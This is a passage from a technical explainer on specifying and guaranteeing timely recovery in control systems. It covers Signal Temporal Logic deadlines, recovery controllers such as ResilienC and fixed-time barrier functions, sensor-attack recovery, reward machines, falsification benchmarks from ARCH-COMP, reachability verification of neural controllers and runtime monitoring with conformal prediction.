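A separate limit on total time is needed when harm builds up from one excursion to the next. An artificial pancreas is an example in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, where Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that episodes of low blood sugar can be too frequent even if each is brief. Their counting operator, C, sets a minimum number of steps, so the owner has to write a maximum for unsafe time as a minimum for safe time. With one reading a minute, a limit of 24 unsafe minutes in any eight hours becomes

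G C^456_[0,479] safe

The interval contains 480 readings, of which at most 24 may be unsafe. The plant in the Markov model averages 44 unsafe minutes in eight hours, so it would usually fail this requirement.

The same operator can relax the holding time. In another of their examples, a battery absorbs surplus solar power until the voltage is acceptable for at least 50 of the next 60 minutes. The plant's owner might similarly accept 27 safe minutes out of 30:

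¬safe U^[0,10] (safe ∧ C^27_[0,29] safe)

Without the extra "safe", the 30 minutes could begin up to three minutes before the plant returned, so a return at minute 13 could satisfy the ten-minute deadline.

Counting minutes still treats all unsafe temperatures alike. If damage depends on how hot the room gets, the owner can limit an accumulated cost instead:

c(t) = ∫ max(0, temperature − 27) du, over the eight hours before t

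The unit is the degree-minute. Ten minutes at 27.5 °C costs 5 degree-minutes, while a steady rise to 32 °C and back over the same ten minutes costs 25. A limit of 60 would allow twelve of the first kind in eight hours but only two of the second. Plain STL has no integrals, but a program can calculate c alongside the temperature and treat it as another signal. The full requirement is then

G (¬safe → R(10, 30)) ∧ G (temperature < 35) ∧ G (c ≤ 60)

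Each part rules out behavior the others allow. The first limits each excursion, the second sets a hard outer limit, and the third limits the accumulated heat.

### Deadlines in standards and rules

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls the time to damage the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The manufacturer has to work out the interval for each design, as the plant's owner did.

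Some electrical standards do give numbers. IEEE 1547-2018, the standard mentioned earlier, limits the overvoltage that grid-connected solar panels, batteries and other local energy sources may cause. Chen, Zhang and colleagues translate these limits into a formula in which voltages are expressed as multiples of the normal peak.

| Voltage above | Total time allowed in any minute |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 16 milliseconds |
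| 1.4 | 3 milliseconds |
| 1.7 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 2.0 | none |

The limits combine severity and total time, since higher voltages get less time. With a reading every 0.1 milliseconds, the formula for the third row is

G C^599984_[0,600000] (v < 1.7)

As written, this allows 17 high readings instead of 16, because the interval includes both endpoints and so contains 600,001 readings.

The standard sets no recovery deadline here, but one follows from it. A single surge above 1.7 has to end within 1.6 milliseconds, which plain STL can express:

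G (v ≥ 1.7 → F_[0,16] v < 1.7)

The holding time depends on how much of the allowance a surge uses, so no fixed pair of α and β can express the requirement. After a surge of the full 1.6 milliseconds, the voltage must stay below 1.7 for nearly a minute, but after a 0.8-millisecond surge, another of the same length may follow almost immediately.

The wording also leaves whoever checks compliance to decide where to measure and how to attribute a surge. The limits apply to voltage that the connected equipment causes on any part of the local grid, but v is measured at one place and may rise for other reasons, such as a lightning strike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose the interval of 0.1 milliseconds, and a slower meter could miss short surges.

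Rules for AI systems can be vaguer about time. Gandhi, Cai and colleagues cite Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act as an example of a legal requirement for a safe mode. It requires that a high-risk system's overseers be able to halt it in a safe state, but sets no time limit. A robot moving at up to 8 metres per second could travel up to 8 metres if it takes one second to stop, and up to 480 metres if it takes a minute.

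## Controllers designed to recover in time

The CTMDP algorithms need a finite list of actions, so a plant with a continuously adjustable valve needs other ways to build α and β into its controller. If the designer has an accurate linear model, a program can search for the best plan. With a nonlinear model, the designer can require every violation to shrink at a certain speed. If there is no model, the controller can learn by trial and error.

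### Planning for recovery and durability

*An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes ResilienC, a controller that plans for the best pair score, which combines the margin before α with the time held beyond β. It requires a linear model:

x(t+1) = F·x(t) + G·u(t)

Here x lists quantities such as position and speed, u lists the control inputs, and F and G are fixed matrices. ResilienC turns the planning problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each step up to a planning horizon H, one variable is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Two counters then run backwards from the horizon:

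- The recovery counter is 0 at a safe step. At an unsafe step, it is one more than at the next step.
- At a safe step, the time-held counter is the number of safe steps in a row from there. At an unsafe step, it copies the value from the next step.

The paper's example has the same pattern of safe and unsafe steps as the earlier ten-step trace:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
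| safe | F | T | T | F | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| Recovery counter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-held counter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At time 0, the condition returns after one step and lasts for two, so with α = 3 and β = 2 the pair score is (2, 0). The zeros at time 9 appear only because both counters start from zero at the horizon, and they are harmless because the program optimises the values at time 0.

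To find every best trade-off, ResilienC solves a series of at most H of these programs. The first maximises the time held and allows even a very slow recovery. Each later program requires a recovery at least one step faster than the previous plan's, until no plan is fast enough. ResilienC then uses the sign-based order to remove every plan that another plan beats, and a decision rule to pick one of the rest. The controller carries out only the first step of that plan, then repeats the whole calculation from the new state.

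As the paper describes it, the procedure starts each new calculation with the full α. Suppose the cooling plant has been out of range for nine minutes, and the new plan needs another eight to bring it back. With α = 10, that plan counts as two minutes early, although the plant will return seven minutes late. To measure the deadline from when the plant first left its range, an engineer has to subtract the elapsed time from α at every step.

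### A car and two delivery robots

In the first study, a simulated car travels at 10 metres per second and has to stay within a metre of the centre of its lane. It starts outside the lane, with α = 1.8 seconds, β = 2.5 seconds and a planning horizon of 6 seconds. The first search finds three plans:

| Plan | Time to return | Time in lane | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
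| 2 | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| 3 | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

Plans 2 and 3 steer back so sharply that the car overshoots and leaves the lane again almost at once. Under the order, all three plans are equally good, but most drivers would prefer to return 0.2 seconds late and then stay in the lane. None of the plans satisfies R. Any plan that did would be in the set, so according to the model, no steering from this start could have met both requirements.

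In the second study, two robots must visit two delivery areas on time while keeping both batteries above a minimum level. Robot 1 starts below that level, so the requirement is false at first. Here α is 25 steps and β is 20. In one plan, robot 2 makes deliveries without recharging. The requirement becomes true after 16 steps but fails 15 steps later, when robot 2's battery drops below the minimum. In another plan, robot 2 recharges first, so recovery takes 29 steps but lasts 24. The third plan takes 28 steps to recover, and the recovery lasts 21.

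The paper compares four decision rules by letting the controller replan for 60 steps in each study:

| Decision rule | Car (seconds) | Robots (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest recovery | (0.3, −2.2) | (9, −5) |
| Longest time held | (−0.2, 1.5) | (−4, 4) |
| Adaptive: favour whichever requirement is harder to meet | (0, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Closest to instant recovery that lasts to the horizon | (−0.2, 1.5) | (−4, 4) |

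Each of the eight runs misses one of the two requirements. The adaptive rule comes closest with the robots, which recover two steps early and miss the holding time by one step. It does badly with the car, which returns to the lane exactly on time but leaves it after half a second.

Some of these results don't fit the claim that the first search finds every best plan. Under the first rule, the car returns in 1.5 seconds, although the search found nothing faster than 1.6. The robots' (2, −1) result is also missing from the first set, and none of the three plans in that set beats it. The paper does not explain either result. The simulation may differ slightly from the planning model, or the solver may have stopped before reaching the exact optimum.

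Planning and choosing an action took an average of 78 milliseconds for the car and 11.5 seconds for the robots on a laptop processor. A step lasts 0.1 seconds in both studies, so the car's controller is on average just fast enough, while the robots' controller is more than a hundred times too slow. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, and that number depends on the length of the formula and the horizon. The paper proposes training a neural network to imitate the planner. The network would be much faster, but the proof of optimality would not apply to it.

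### When the condition already holds

The paper also proves that controllers with the best possible robustness in time are a special case of ResilienC. The result applies only if the formula can be true from the start, so it does not apply to a plant that is already out of range. When it does apply, the recovery time is zero, and keeping the condition true for as long as possible gives the best value for both parts of the pair.

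The proof also assumes that robustness in time equals the time for which the formula stays true. This is correct for a single threshold and for thresholds joined by "and" or "always", but it can be wrong for "or". Suppose a data centre needs room A or room B to be in range. One plan keeps A in range for five readings, after which both rooms are out of range. Another keeps A in range for three readings and then B for eight. By the standard rules, the first plan has the higher robustness in time, 4 against 2, although the second satisfies the requirement for more than twice as long. The result as stated in the paper therefore does not cover every STL formula.

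### Forcing a return within a fixed time

Searching for a plan at every step can take too long, and ResilienC works only with linear models. A barrier function h avoids both problems. It is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside it, and the controller must always choose an input that makes h change in a prescribed way. For the cooling plant, h can be 27 minus the temperature. The violation v = −h, the number of degrees above the limit, is easier to follow.

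A common rule is that v must shrink by a fixed proportion every minute. The violation then approaches zero but never has to reach it, so the rule sets no deadline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, describe an older remedy that replaces v by a power of v below one:

dv/dt ≤ −p·v^q, with 0 < q < 1

Small violations then shrink faster than under the proportional rule, and v reaches zero within v₀^(1−q)/(p(1−q)), where v₀ is the initial violation. This time still grows with v₀. Adding a power above one speeds up the return from large violations as well, so that one time limit covers every start. With powers of 1/2 and 3/2, the rule is

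dv/dt ≤ −a·(√v + v√v)

At equality, the return takes (2/a)·arctan(√v₀), which is always less than π/a. For a ten-minute deadline, a = π/10, or about 0.314, is enough.

| Starting temperature | Minutes to return | Initial cooling, °C per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 30 °C | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 35 °C | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The last column shows the difficulty. If the plant can cool the room by at most 1 °C a minute, it cannot follow the rule when the room is warmer than about 28.5 °C. Suppose it runs at full power until it can follow the rule, and then follows it exactly. From 35 °C, it takes 6.4 minutes at full power and another 5.7 minutes under the rule, so it misses the deadline by about two minutes. With this limit on cooling, the ten-minute guarantee holds only for starting temperatures up to 32.9 °C.

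No other rule could restore a guarantee for every start, because even constant full power cannot bring the plant back from above 37 °C in ten minutes. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the original fixed-time theorem doesn't apply to systems with limited inputs. *Prescribed-time convergence with input constraints* (2019) proves that the set of starts with a guaranteed return grows with the input limit and the time allowed. This relationship can also help in choosing equipment. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest input limit with which a disturbed system can still satisfy its formula. To return from 35 °C in ten minutes, the cooling plant needs at least 0.8 °C a minute, plus enough to cancel disturbances.

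### A rule that allows for limited inputs

Garg, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions*, add a term that relaxes the rule when the inputs are too weak:

dv/dt ≤ δ·v − a·v^(1+1/μ) − a·v^(1−1/μ)

(The published inequality takes fractional powers of a negative number, so the version here restates it in terms of v.) At every moment, a small optimisation program chooses the input and the relaxation δ, with a penalty for making either of them large. The number μ is greater than 1, and the rule in the table had μ = 2 and δ = 0. The guarantee depends on the ratio ρ = δ/(2a). If ρ stays below 1, the system returns from any start within

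μπ / (a·√(1 − ρ²))

If ρ is 1 or more, the guarantee covers only starts with

v ≤ k^μ · (ρ − √(ρ² − 1))^μ

and the time limit becomes μk/(a(1 − k)), where the designer chooses k between 0 and 1. With μ = 2, ρ = 1.25 and k = 0.8, for instance, only violations up to 0.16 qualify. The proof takes an upper limit on ρ as an assumption, and Garg and colleagues suggest using simulations to choose settings that respect it.

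They tested the controller on a simulated Segway that had to be in a target set, with a tilt of at most 0.5 radians, at the end of every 0.25-second interval. In between, it could leave the target set as long as it stayed inside a larger safe set. The Segway started at a tilt of 0.495 radians and soon left the target set. The fixed-time controller brought it back before the 0.25-second deadline, but a controller that reduced the error exponentially did not, which left the higher-level planner with no feasible plan. The comparison used only one starting tilt, which the researchers chose to be close to the limit.

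Li and colleagues avoid fractional powers, which can make the controller chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth, at the edge of the safe set. They return to the proportional rule but aim for a point inside the set. If the plant aims for m degrees below 27 °C and removes a proportion k of the remaining gap per minute, it is back in range after

(1/k) · ln((v₀ + m)/m)

From 30 °C with m = 1, a ten-minute return needs k = 0.139 and an initial cooling rate of 0.55 °C a minute. From 35 °C, the same return needs almost 2 °C a minute. To stay within the plant's limit of 1 °C a minute, the controller would have to aim for about 13 °C, then switch to a higher target once the room was back in range.

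In simulation, Li and colleagues' robot reached its target area within six seconds from each of ten random starting positions, without hitting an obstacle. In a separate comparison, the older rule led to a collision after about five seconds. The method applies when the input directly controls how fast the violation changes. Steering a car changes its position in the lane only indirectly, and Li and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

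Once the system is back in the safe set, these rules keep it there as long as the model is accurate and the inputs are strong enough. That would satisfy any required holding time β, whereas ResilienC may have to accept a shorter holding time to recover faster. An unexpected disturbance can still push the system out.

### Recovering when the sensors are wrong

All these controllers need the current state as input. If an attacker makes the cooling plant's sensor show 20 °C, a controller that relies on the reading will turn off the cooling while the room heats up. To recover, the controller has to determine the system's actual state and how much time it has left.

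Suppose the last trustworthy reading was 26 °C, accurate to within half a degree. The attack went unnoticed for four minutes, during which the cooling was off and the room warmed by 0.4 to 0.6 °C a minute. Full cooling lowers the temperature by 0.8 to 1 °C a minute. The servers suffer damage at 35 °C, and the target range is 23 to 27 °C. Recovery then has four steps:

1. Estimate the true state. Starting from the last trustworthy reading, the model puts the temperature between 27.1 and 28.9 °C.
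2. Calculate the deadline. Reachability analysis tracks every state the system could be in. Without cooling, the hottest possible room would reach 35 °C in (35 − 28.9)/0.6, or about 10.2 minutes.
3. Steer every possible state into the target range before the deadline. Three minutes of full cooling put the temperature between 24.1 and 26.5 °C.
4. Hold it there. If the controller can balance the heat to within 0.1 °C a minute, the room certainly stays in range for another five minutes.

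The deadline in the second step comes from the present emergency, whereas the owner fixed α in advance. In the fourth step, the uncertainty keeps growing without a working sensor, so the controller can guarantee that the recovery holds for only five of the 30 minutes that β requires. It needs another trustworthy sensor before those five minutes end.

Slow detection can make recovery impossible to guarantee even if the room is still below 35 °C. After ten unnoticed minutes, the temperature would be between 29.5 and 32.5 °C. The hottest possible room would need at least 6.9 minutes of full cooling to reach 27 °C, but the coolest would drop below 23 °C after 6.5 minutes. No single length of cooling works for both.

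A severe sensor attack can also leave the controller with several separate possible states. If one sensor reads 25 °C and another reads 33 °C, and either reading could be false, the controller needs an action that is safe in both cases. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and Ames (2024) work out exactly which states are possible in discrete-time linear systems, and what is then required to keep the system safe.

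*Resilience of Industrial Control Systems Using Signal Temporal Logic And Autotuning Mechanism* (Agbo and Mehrpouyan, 2023) tests a simpler response to attacks and faults. STL formulas monitor the critical processes of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard chemical plant simulation. The system automatically retunes its controller only when the robustness score shows a serious enough violation. Agbo and Mehrpouyan report prompt detection and efficient recovery. But retuning does not determine how much time is left before danger, and a retuned controller that still relies on a false reading will steer the plant to the wrong state.

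### Learning from STL scores

Reinforcement learning can train a controller on a simulator or a machine, without equations for the system. The controller tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. The robustness score of the STL formula is an obvious reward for recovery, but using it causes a problem with memory.

As in the CTMDP, the best action may depend on the time left before the deadline, but a controller that receives only the temperature does not have this information. Standard learning methods also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas the score of R depends on up to 40 minutes of history.

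One solution is to give the controller all the recent readings, which means about 40 numbers at one reading a minute but 48,000 at 20 readings a second. A more compact solution is to add only what the requirement needs. For triggered R, this is the current mode (in range, out of range or holding) and the time since it began. These are the locations and the clock of the timed automaton that checked the same requirement in a random model.

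A reward machine provides this kind of memory. It has a small set of states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives rewards for those moves. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, define the events with STL formulas. They prefer formulas that cover short periods, because the score of a long requirement is a poor guide to the outcome until most of the run is over. The controller receives the machine's state and the short-term scores alongside its ordinary observations. Their examples are a grid world, a cart balancing a pole and a motorway simulation. The designer builds the machine by hand for each task.

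Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, generate a reward machine automatically from the formula. In their example, the system must eventually reach a target region and return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each observation outside the region starts a new timer, which succeeds if the system returns in time and fails otherwise. The machine divides one unit of weight among its timers and its main state. At each step, it gives a reward proportional to the weight that has not failed and is not still pending a return.

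The experiments used a task with a deadline in five simulated environments, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. A position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. After each visit to either target region, the signal had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps. The alternatives were controllers that saw the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values and one with a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. These controllers received the robustness score as their reward.

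Without the 30-step deadline, the reward machine quickly reached a 100% success rate, and the alternatives matched it in only one environment. With the deadline, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine still succeeded always or nearly always. Even a view of the whole 500-step episode did not close the gap. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from memory, because the reward also differed. The deadline also had no holding time, so the experiment tested recoverability but not durability.

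Bozkurt and colleagues prove a guarantee only for controllers whose expected total reward is exactly 1, the maximum. Such a controller satisfies the formula with probability 1. An expected total of 0.95 does not imply a 95% success rate, because a run that misses a deadline loses only the weight of the failed timers. In their example, each reading clearly outside the region gives half of the main state's remaining weight to a new timer. After ten such readings, less than a thousandth is left, so missing the deadline on a later excursion barely reduces the total reward. The memory also holds a fixed number of timers, 50 in the tests, and any timer that does not fit counts as a failure.

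### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResilienC | The best trade-offs between recovery and holding time within the planning horizon | An exact linear model, a known state and enough computing time |
| Fixed-time barrier function | Return within a set time from a known region, and no further departure | An accurate model, a known state and strong enough inputs |
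| Recovery from sensor attacks | Every possible state reaches the target range before danger | Limits on the model's error and a trustworthy earlier reading |
| Reward machine | Satisfaction with probability 1 if the expected reward is exactly 1 | The same conditions in use as in training |

Only the barrier function and the sensor-recovery method can guarantee in advance that the system will meet a particular deadline. ResilienC finds the best plan even when no plan meets the deadline. For the reward machine, test runs can estimate the expected reward but cannot prove that it is exactly 1.

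A designer can combine a learned controller with a more predictable one that takes over when necessary. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) calculates a "tube" around a robot's planned path, a region from which a recovery controller can still bring the robot back. Any other controller may operate while the robot is inside the tube, and a single calculation checks whether the robot is inside.

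For the cooling plant, the tube narrows as the deadline approaches because the backup controller has less time to lower the temperature. If the backup can reliably cool the room by 1 °C a minute, the learned controller can keep running at 30 °C with five minutes left, but the backup has to take over at once if the room is still at 30 °C with three minutes left.

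## Testing, proving and monitoring recovery in AI-controlled machines

Engineers can search through simulations for cases where a finished controller breaks a recovery requirement. They can also try to prove mathematically that a model of the machine never breaks the requirement, or use a monitor to track each recovery while the machine is running.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate its formula. A tool describes the input by a few numbers, such as the successive levels of a command, and simulates the system's response. It then calculates the formula's robustness, the score that is negative when the formula is false, and uses the scores so far to choose the next input. The search ends when a score falls below zero or the tool reaches its limit on simulations.

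The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for this, and one of its benchmarks is a recovery requirement for a neural network. The network holds a levitating magnet at a commanded position, Ref, which can be anywhere from 1 to 3. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give a requirement for the magnet's actual position, Pos, that is equivalent to

G^[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref| → F^[0,2] G^[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref| )

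Whenever the error exceeds the tolerance, it must return within the tolerance in at most 2 seconds (the recovery deadline) and then stay there for at least 1 second (the holding time). The competition uses α and β for 0.005 and 0.03, which are tolerances, not times. With a commanded position of 2, the magnet may be off by up to 0.005 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.065.

This is the stabilization template with a trigger, so it can still be satisfied after a failed first return if a later return is in time and lasts. Triggered R(2, 1) is stricter, so any command that violates the benchmark also violates triggered R(2, 1). The command may jump, but its jumps must be at least three seconds apart. This is the sum of the deadline and the holding time, so a new jump never interrupts a recovery that is on schedule.

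Here, a score of −0.01 means that at some moment the error was at least 0.01 above the tolerance, and that every one-second period starting in the next two seconds also contained such an error.

Each tool had ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. The table covers commands made up of three constant levels and includes a looser version of the requirement with 4% instead of 3%. The averages include only the runs that found a violation.

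| Search method | 3% version | 4% version |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 10 of 10 runs, 277 simulations on average | 4 of 10 runs, 358 simulations |
| ForeSee, which targets parts of the formula separately | 10 of 10 runs, 127 simulations | 5 of 10 runs, 809 simulations |
| GLLMPro, which asks a language model for commands | 10 of 10 runs, 158 simulations | 10 of 10 runs, 170 simulations |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, which fits a statistical model to the scores | 10 of 10 runs, 76 simulations | 0 of 10 runs |

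An independent checker confirmed all the violations reported by ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo, so the simulated controller does not meet its requirement. An engineer can replay the same commands on the physical magnet to check whether the simulation was right. These violations do not show how often the controller would fail in service, because real commands may differ greatly from the ones in the search.

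The comparison is slightly unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo, which had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the magnet. GLLMPro's result on the 4% version is the most surprising. GLLMPro gives an OpenAI model from August 2025 the requirement, the permitted inputs and the scores of earlier attempts, and asks for up to eight new commands at a time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tests a similar tool on the 2025 competition's benchmarks, including the magnet, with almost no tuning for individual problems. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses the magnet. It learns equations for the magnet's behaviour, then solves an optimal control problem to search for a command that violates the requirement.

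### When the search finds nothing

The competition also allows freer commands, with more jumps. In ten runs of 1,500 simulations each, no random command of this kind violated the 4% version. This shows with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 5,000 commands drawn the same way would violate it. But it does not show that the controller meets the requirement, and ForeSee found violations in nine of its ten runs.

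Another benchmark has an even wider gap between methods. Five simulated cars drive in a line, and the last two must repeatedly be at least 8 units apart:

G^[0,65] F^[0,30] G^[0,5] (gap ≥ 8)

Random search again found no violations in 15,000 simulations. CRLFal, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the inputs, found violations in eight of ten runs, after 44 simulations on average. An engineer who had tried only random inputs would have run many simulations and still wrongly believed that the cars met the requirement.

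Part-X, a variant of Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of inputs that violate the requirement, to make searches that find no violation more informative. For the magnet with three-level commands, it puts the share between 0 and 13.6% with 95% confidence. This range includes the rate of about 0.4% from the random search, which needed 277 attempts per violation. For the cars, Part-X found no violation and reported both bounds as zero, although violations exist. Its bounds come from a statistical model fitted to the simulations, and such a model can miss a small violating region that no simulation entered.

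A search that finds no violation therefore shows only that these methods found none with this budget and these kinds of input. The evidence is stronger if the same methods find violations of a slightly stricter version of the requirement, because that shows they can find failures of this type.

### Computing every possible run at once

A proof has to cover every run from a whole set of starting states. Reachability analysis follows all these runs together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the basic step, which a program repeats until it reaches the end of the period:

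1. Start with a box that contains every state the machine could be in.
2. Bound the network's output for all states in the box, by passing upper and lower limits through its layers.
3. Bound where the machine could move under any of those outputs before the controller's next reading.
4. Use the resulting set as the new starting set.

Exact sets of reachable states are generally too hard to compute, so each step over-approximates by giving a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If this larger set lies within the safe range, so does every real run. If part of it lies outside, the result doesn't show whether a real run leaves the range or only the added margin does. The margins tend to grow because each step starts from an already enlarged set.

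Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, show how to evaluate STL on such sets. A threshold predicate is true if every state in the set satisfies it, false if none does, and "unknown" if only some do. A fourth value, "inconclusive", covers times that the program has not reached yet. The program needs to compute further ahead if a formula is inconclusive, and to compute more precise sets if it is unknown.

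### Why recovery is harder to prove than safety

Over-approximation affects "always safe" in a simple way, because every run has to be safe at the same times. Runs can recover at different times, however. Suppose the cooling plant has two possible runs after a disturbance. One is in range from minute 1 to minute 32, and the other from minute 3 to minute 34. Both return to range within ten minutes and stay there for 31 minutes, so both meet the owner's requirement.

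A set that contains both runs is entirely in range only from minute 3 to minute 32. That is 29 minutes, short of the 30 required by the stabilization formula F^[0,10] G^[0,30] safe, so the result is unknown. As Lercher and Althoff explain, each run's lasting stay in range may begin at a different time, but the set-based check needs one starting time that works for all runs. They therefore split the starting states into smaller sets and analyse each separately. If the two runs fall into different sets, the program can prove the formula for both.

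The resilience formula R(10, 30) has another problem that splitting does not remove. It requires the plant to be out of range until its lasting stay in range begins. Between minutes 1 and 3, one run is in range and the other is out, so neither "safe" nor "not safe" is true of the whole set. R would therefore be unknown even if both runs then stayed in range forever. A smaller starting set shortens this mixed period, but in continuous time even runs from a small set rarely cross the threshold at the same instant.

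A modeller can avoid the problem by adding the timed automaton from the random model to the machine's equations. Every state then includes a mode, "out" or "holding", and a clock. The requirement becomes that the machine never reaches a state where the mode is "out" and the clock is above α, and never leaves the range while the mode is "holding" and the clock is below β. This is an "always" requirement, so the runs no longer have to return together. However, the model now has sudden changes of mode, which are harder to analyse than smooth motion.

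Verification tools should also distinguish "unknown" from "false". In one of Lercher and Althoff's tests, a bouncing ball had to keep falling until it was within 0.01 of the ground. With time steps of 0.01 seconds the result was unknown, and with steps of 0.002 seconds the program proved the requirement. An older method reported the requirement as false because it reported every failure to prove a formula as a violation. That method translates STL into reachset temporal logic. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains that a predicate in this logic can be required of all states in the reachable set.

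Using smaller steps throughout the computation takes longer and can add to the accumulated error. In *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025) record which sets caused an unknown result and refine only those. They tested this on a two-variable oscillator with no neural controller. It had to reach one region between one and two seconds after entering another. The refinement reduced the undecided part of the first seven seconds from 4.5 seconds to 0.5. One verdict took 0.76 seconds, compared with 16.1 for Lercher and Althoff's method in the CORA tool. A method similar to Lercher and Althoff's took 4.15 seconds in Besset and colleagues' own software, so some of the gain comes from the software.

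### What tools can prove about neural controllers

Another category of the 2026 competition requires proofs about machines with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks, three of which resemble recovery requirements.

| Machine | Requirement | Result and running time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | Angle in range from 0.5 to 1 second | Proved by CORA (4.1 s), CROWN-Reach (0.6 s) and JuliaReach (4.1 s) |
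| Quadrotor, 12 variables | Height reaches 0.94 to 1.06 and stays there, over a horizon of 5 seconds | Proved by CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (58 min); unknown with JuliaReach |
| Cart with a pole, 4 variables | Settled from 8 to 10 seconds | Proved by CORA (227 s), for a smaller starting set |

The quadrotor is the largest of these. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and updates the controls every 0.1 seconds. Each of the drone's three position and three velocity coordinates can start up to 0.4 away from zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide these starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when all six starting ranges were a hundred times narrower. The requirement sets no separate deadline for reaching the height band and no minimum holding time, so the proof is weaker evidence of recovery than the running times might suggest.

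The pendulum's requirement is closer to the form used here. Almost all of the starting angles are out of range, and the pendulum must return within half a second and then stay in range for half a second. The proof assumes that the controller reads the angle every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and it found a run in which the pendulum does not return in time. Both results are correct, but they concern different models. An engineer who changes how often a controller reads its sensors therefore needs a new proof.

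For the cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the program must pass a set through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which in four dimensions leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple, with no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Some current tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but when a network repeatedly interacts with a machine, each step adds error. Training the network on whole sets of states instead of single points can help. On a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to check a network with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to check one trained on sets.

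A completed proof covers every run from the stated starting set, including runs that no test would find. It does not cover runs that start elsewhere, sensor failures, or a machine that behaves differently from its equations. The magnet's controller cannot be proved to meet the requirement, because the search found violations.

### Why the verdict comes late

A monitor checks the machine while it runs, so its verdict on a recovery can be "not yet known" for up to α + β, as with an incomplete recording. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for this delay, in which each timed operator adds the upper end of its interval to the length of recording its contents need. The rule gives 3 seconds for each recovery of the magnet.

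The verdict often comes earlier, depending on what happens after the plant leaves its range at minute 0:

| What happens | Verdict | When |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at minute 4 and stays | true | minute 34 |
| Returns at minute 10 and stays | true | minute 40 |
| Does not return by minute 10 | false | just after minute 10 |
| Returns at minute 10 and leaves at minute 39 | false | minute 39 |

A longer holding time β delays every "true" verdict by the same amount. The "false" verdict for a missed deadline does not depend on β, but it comes only after the deadline has passed. That is still useful for starting an emergency shutdown, but to help the machine recover on time, the monitor has to predict the miss before the deadline.

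### Predictions with calibrated error bounds

A neural network can forecast the rest of a recovery from the readings so far, but the forecast may be wrong. Conformal prediction uses its errors on past runs to bound the error on the next one. This requires no assumption about how the network works.

For the cooling plant, suppose the monitor forecasts the return time four minutes into each excursion. The owner collects 99 earlier excursions that were still in progress at that point and were not used to train the network. Each excursion's error is its actual return time minus the forecast. The owner takes the 90th smallest error. If it is 2 minutes, the next return will come no more than 2 minutes after its forecast, with a probability of at least 90%. At that probability, a forecast of minute 7 means a return by minute 9, which is in time. A forecast of minute 9 means only a return by minute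 11, so the monitor cannot give assurance.

With K past runs and an accepted failure probability δ, the bound is the r-th smallest error, where r is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If r is greater than K, there is no finite bound. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least 9 past runs, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

The owner can bound the holding time in the same way. If each bound holds with a probability of 95%, both hold with a probability of at least 90%. Zhao and colleagues instead bound the error in the formula's robustness. If the forecast robustness exceeds this bound, the run satisfies the formula with at least the required probability.

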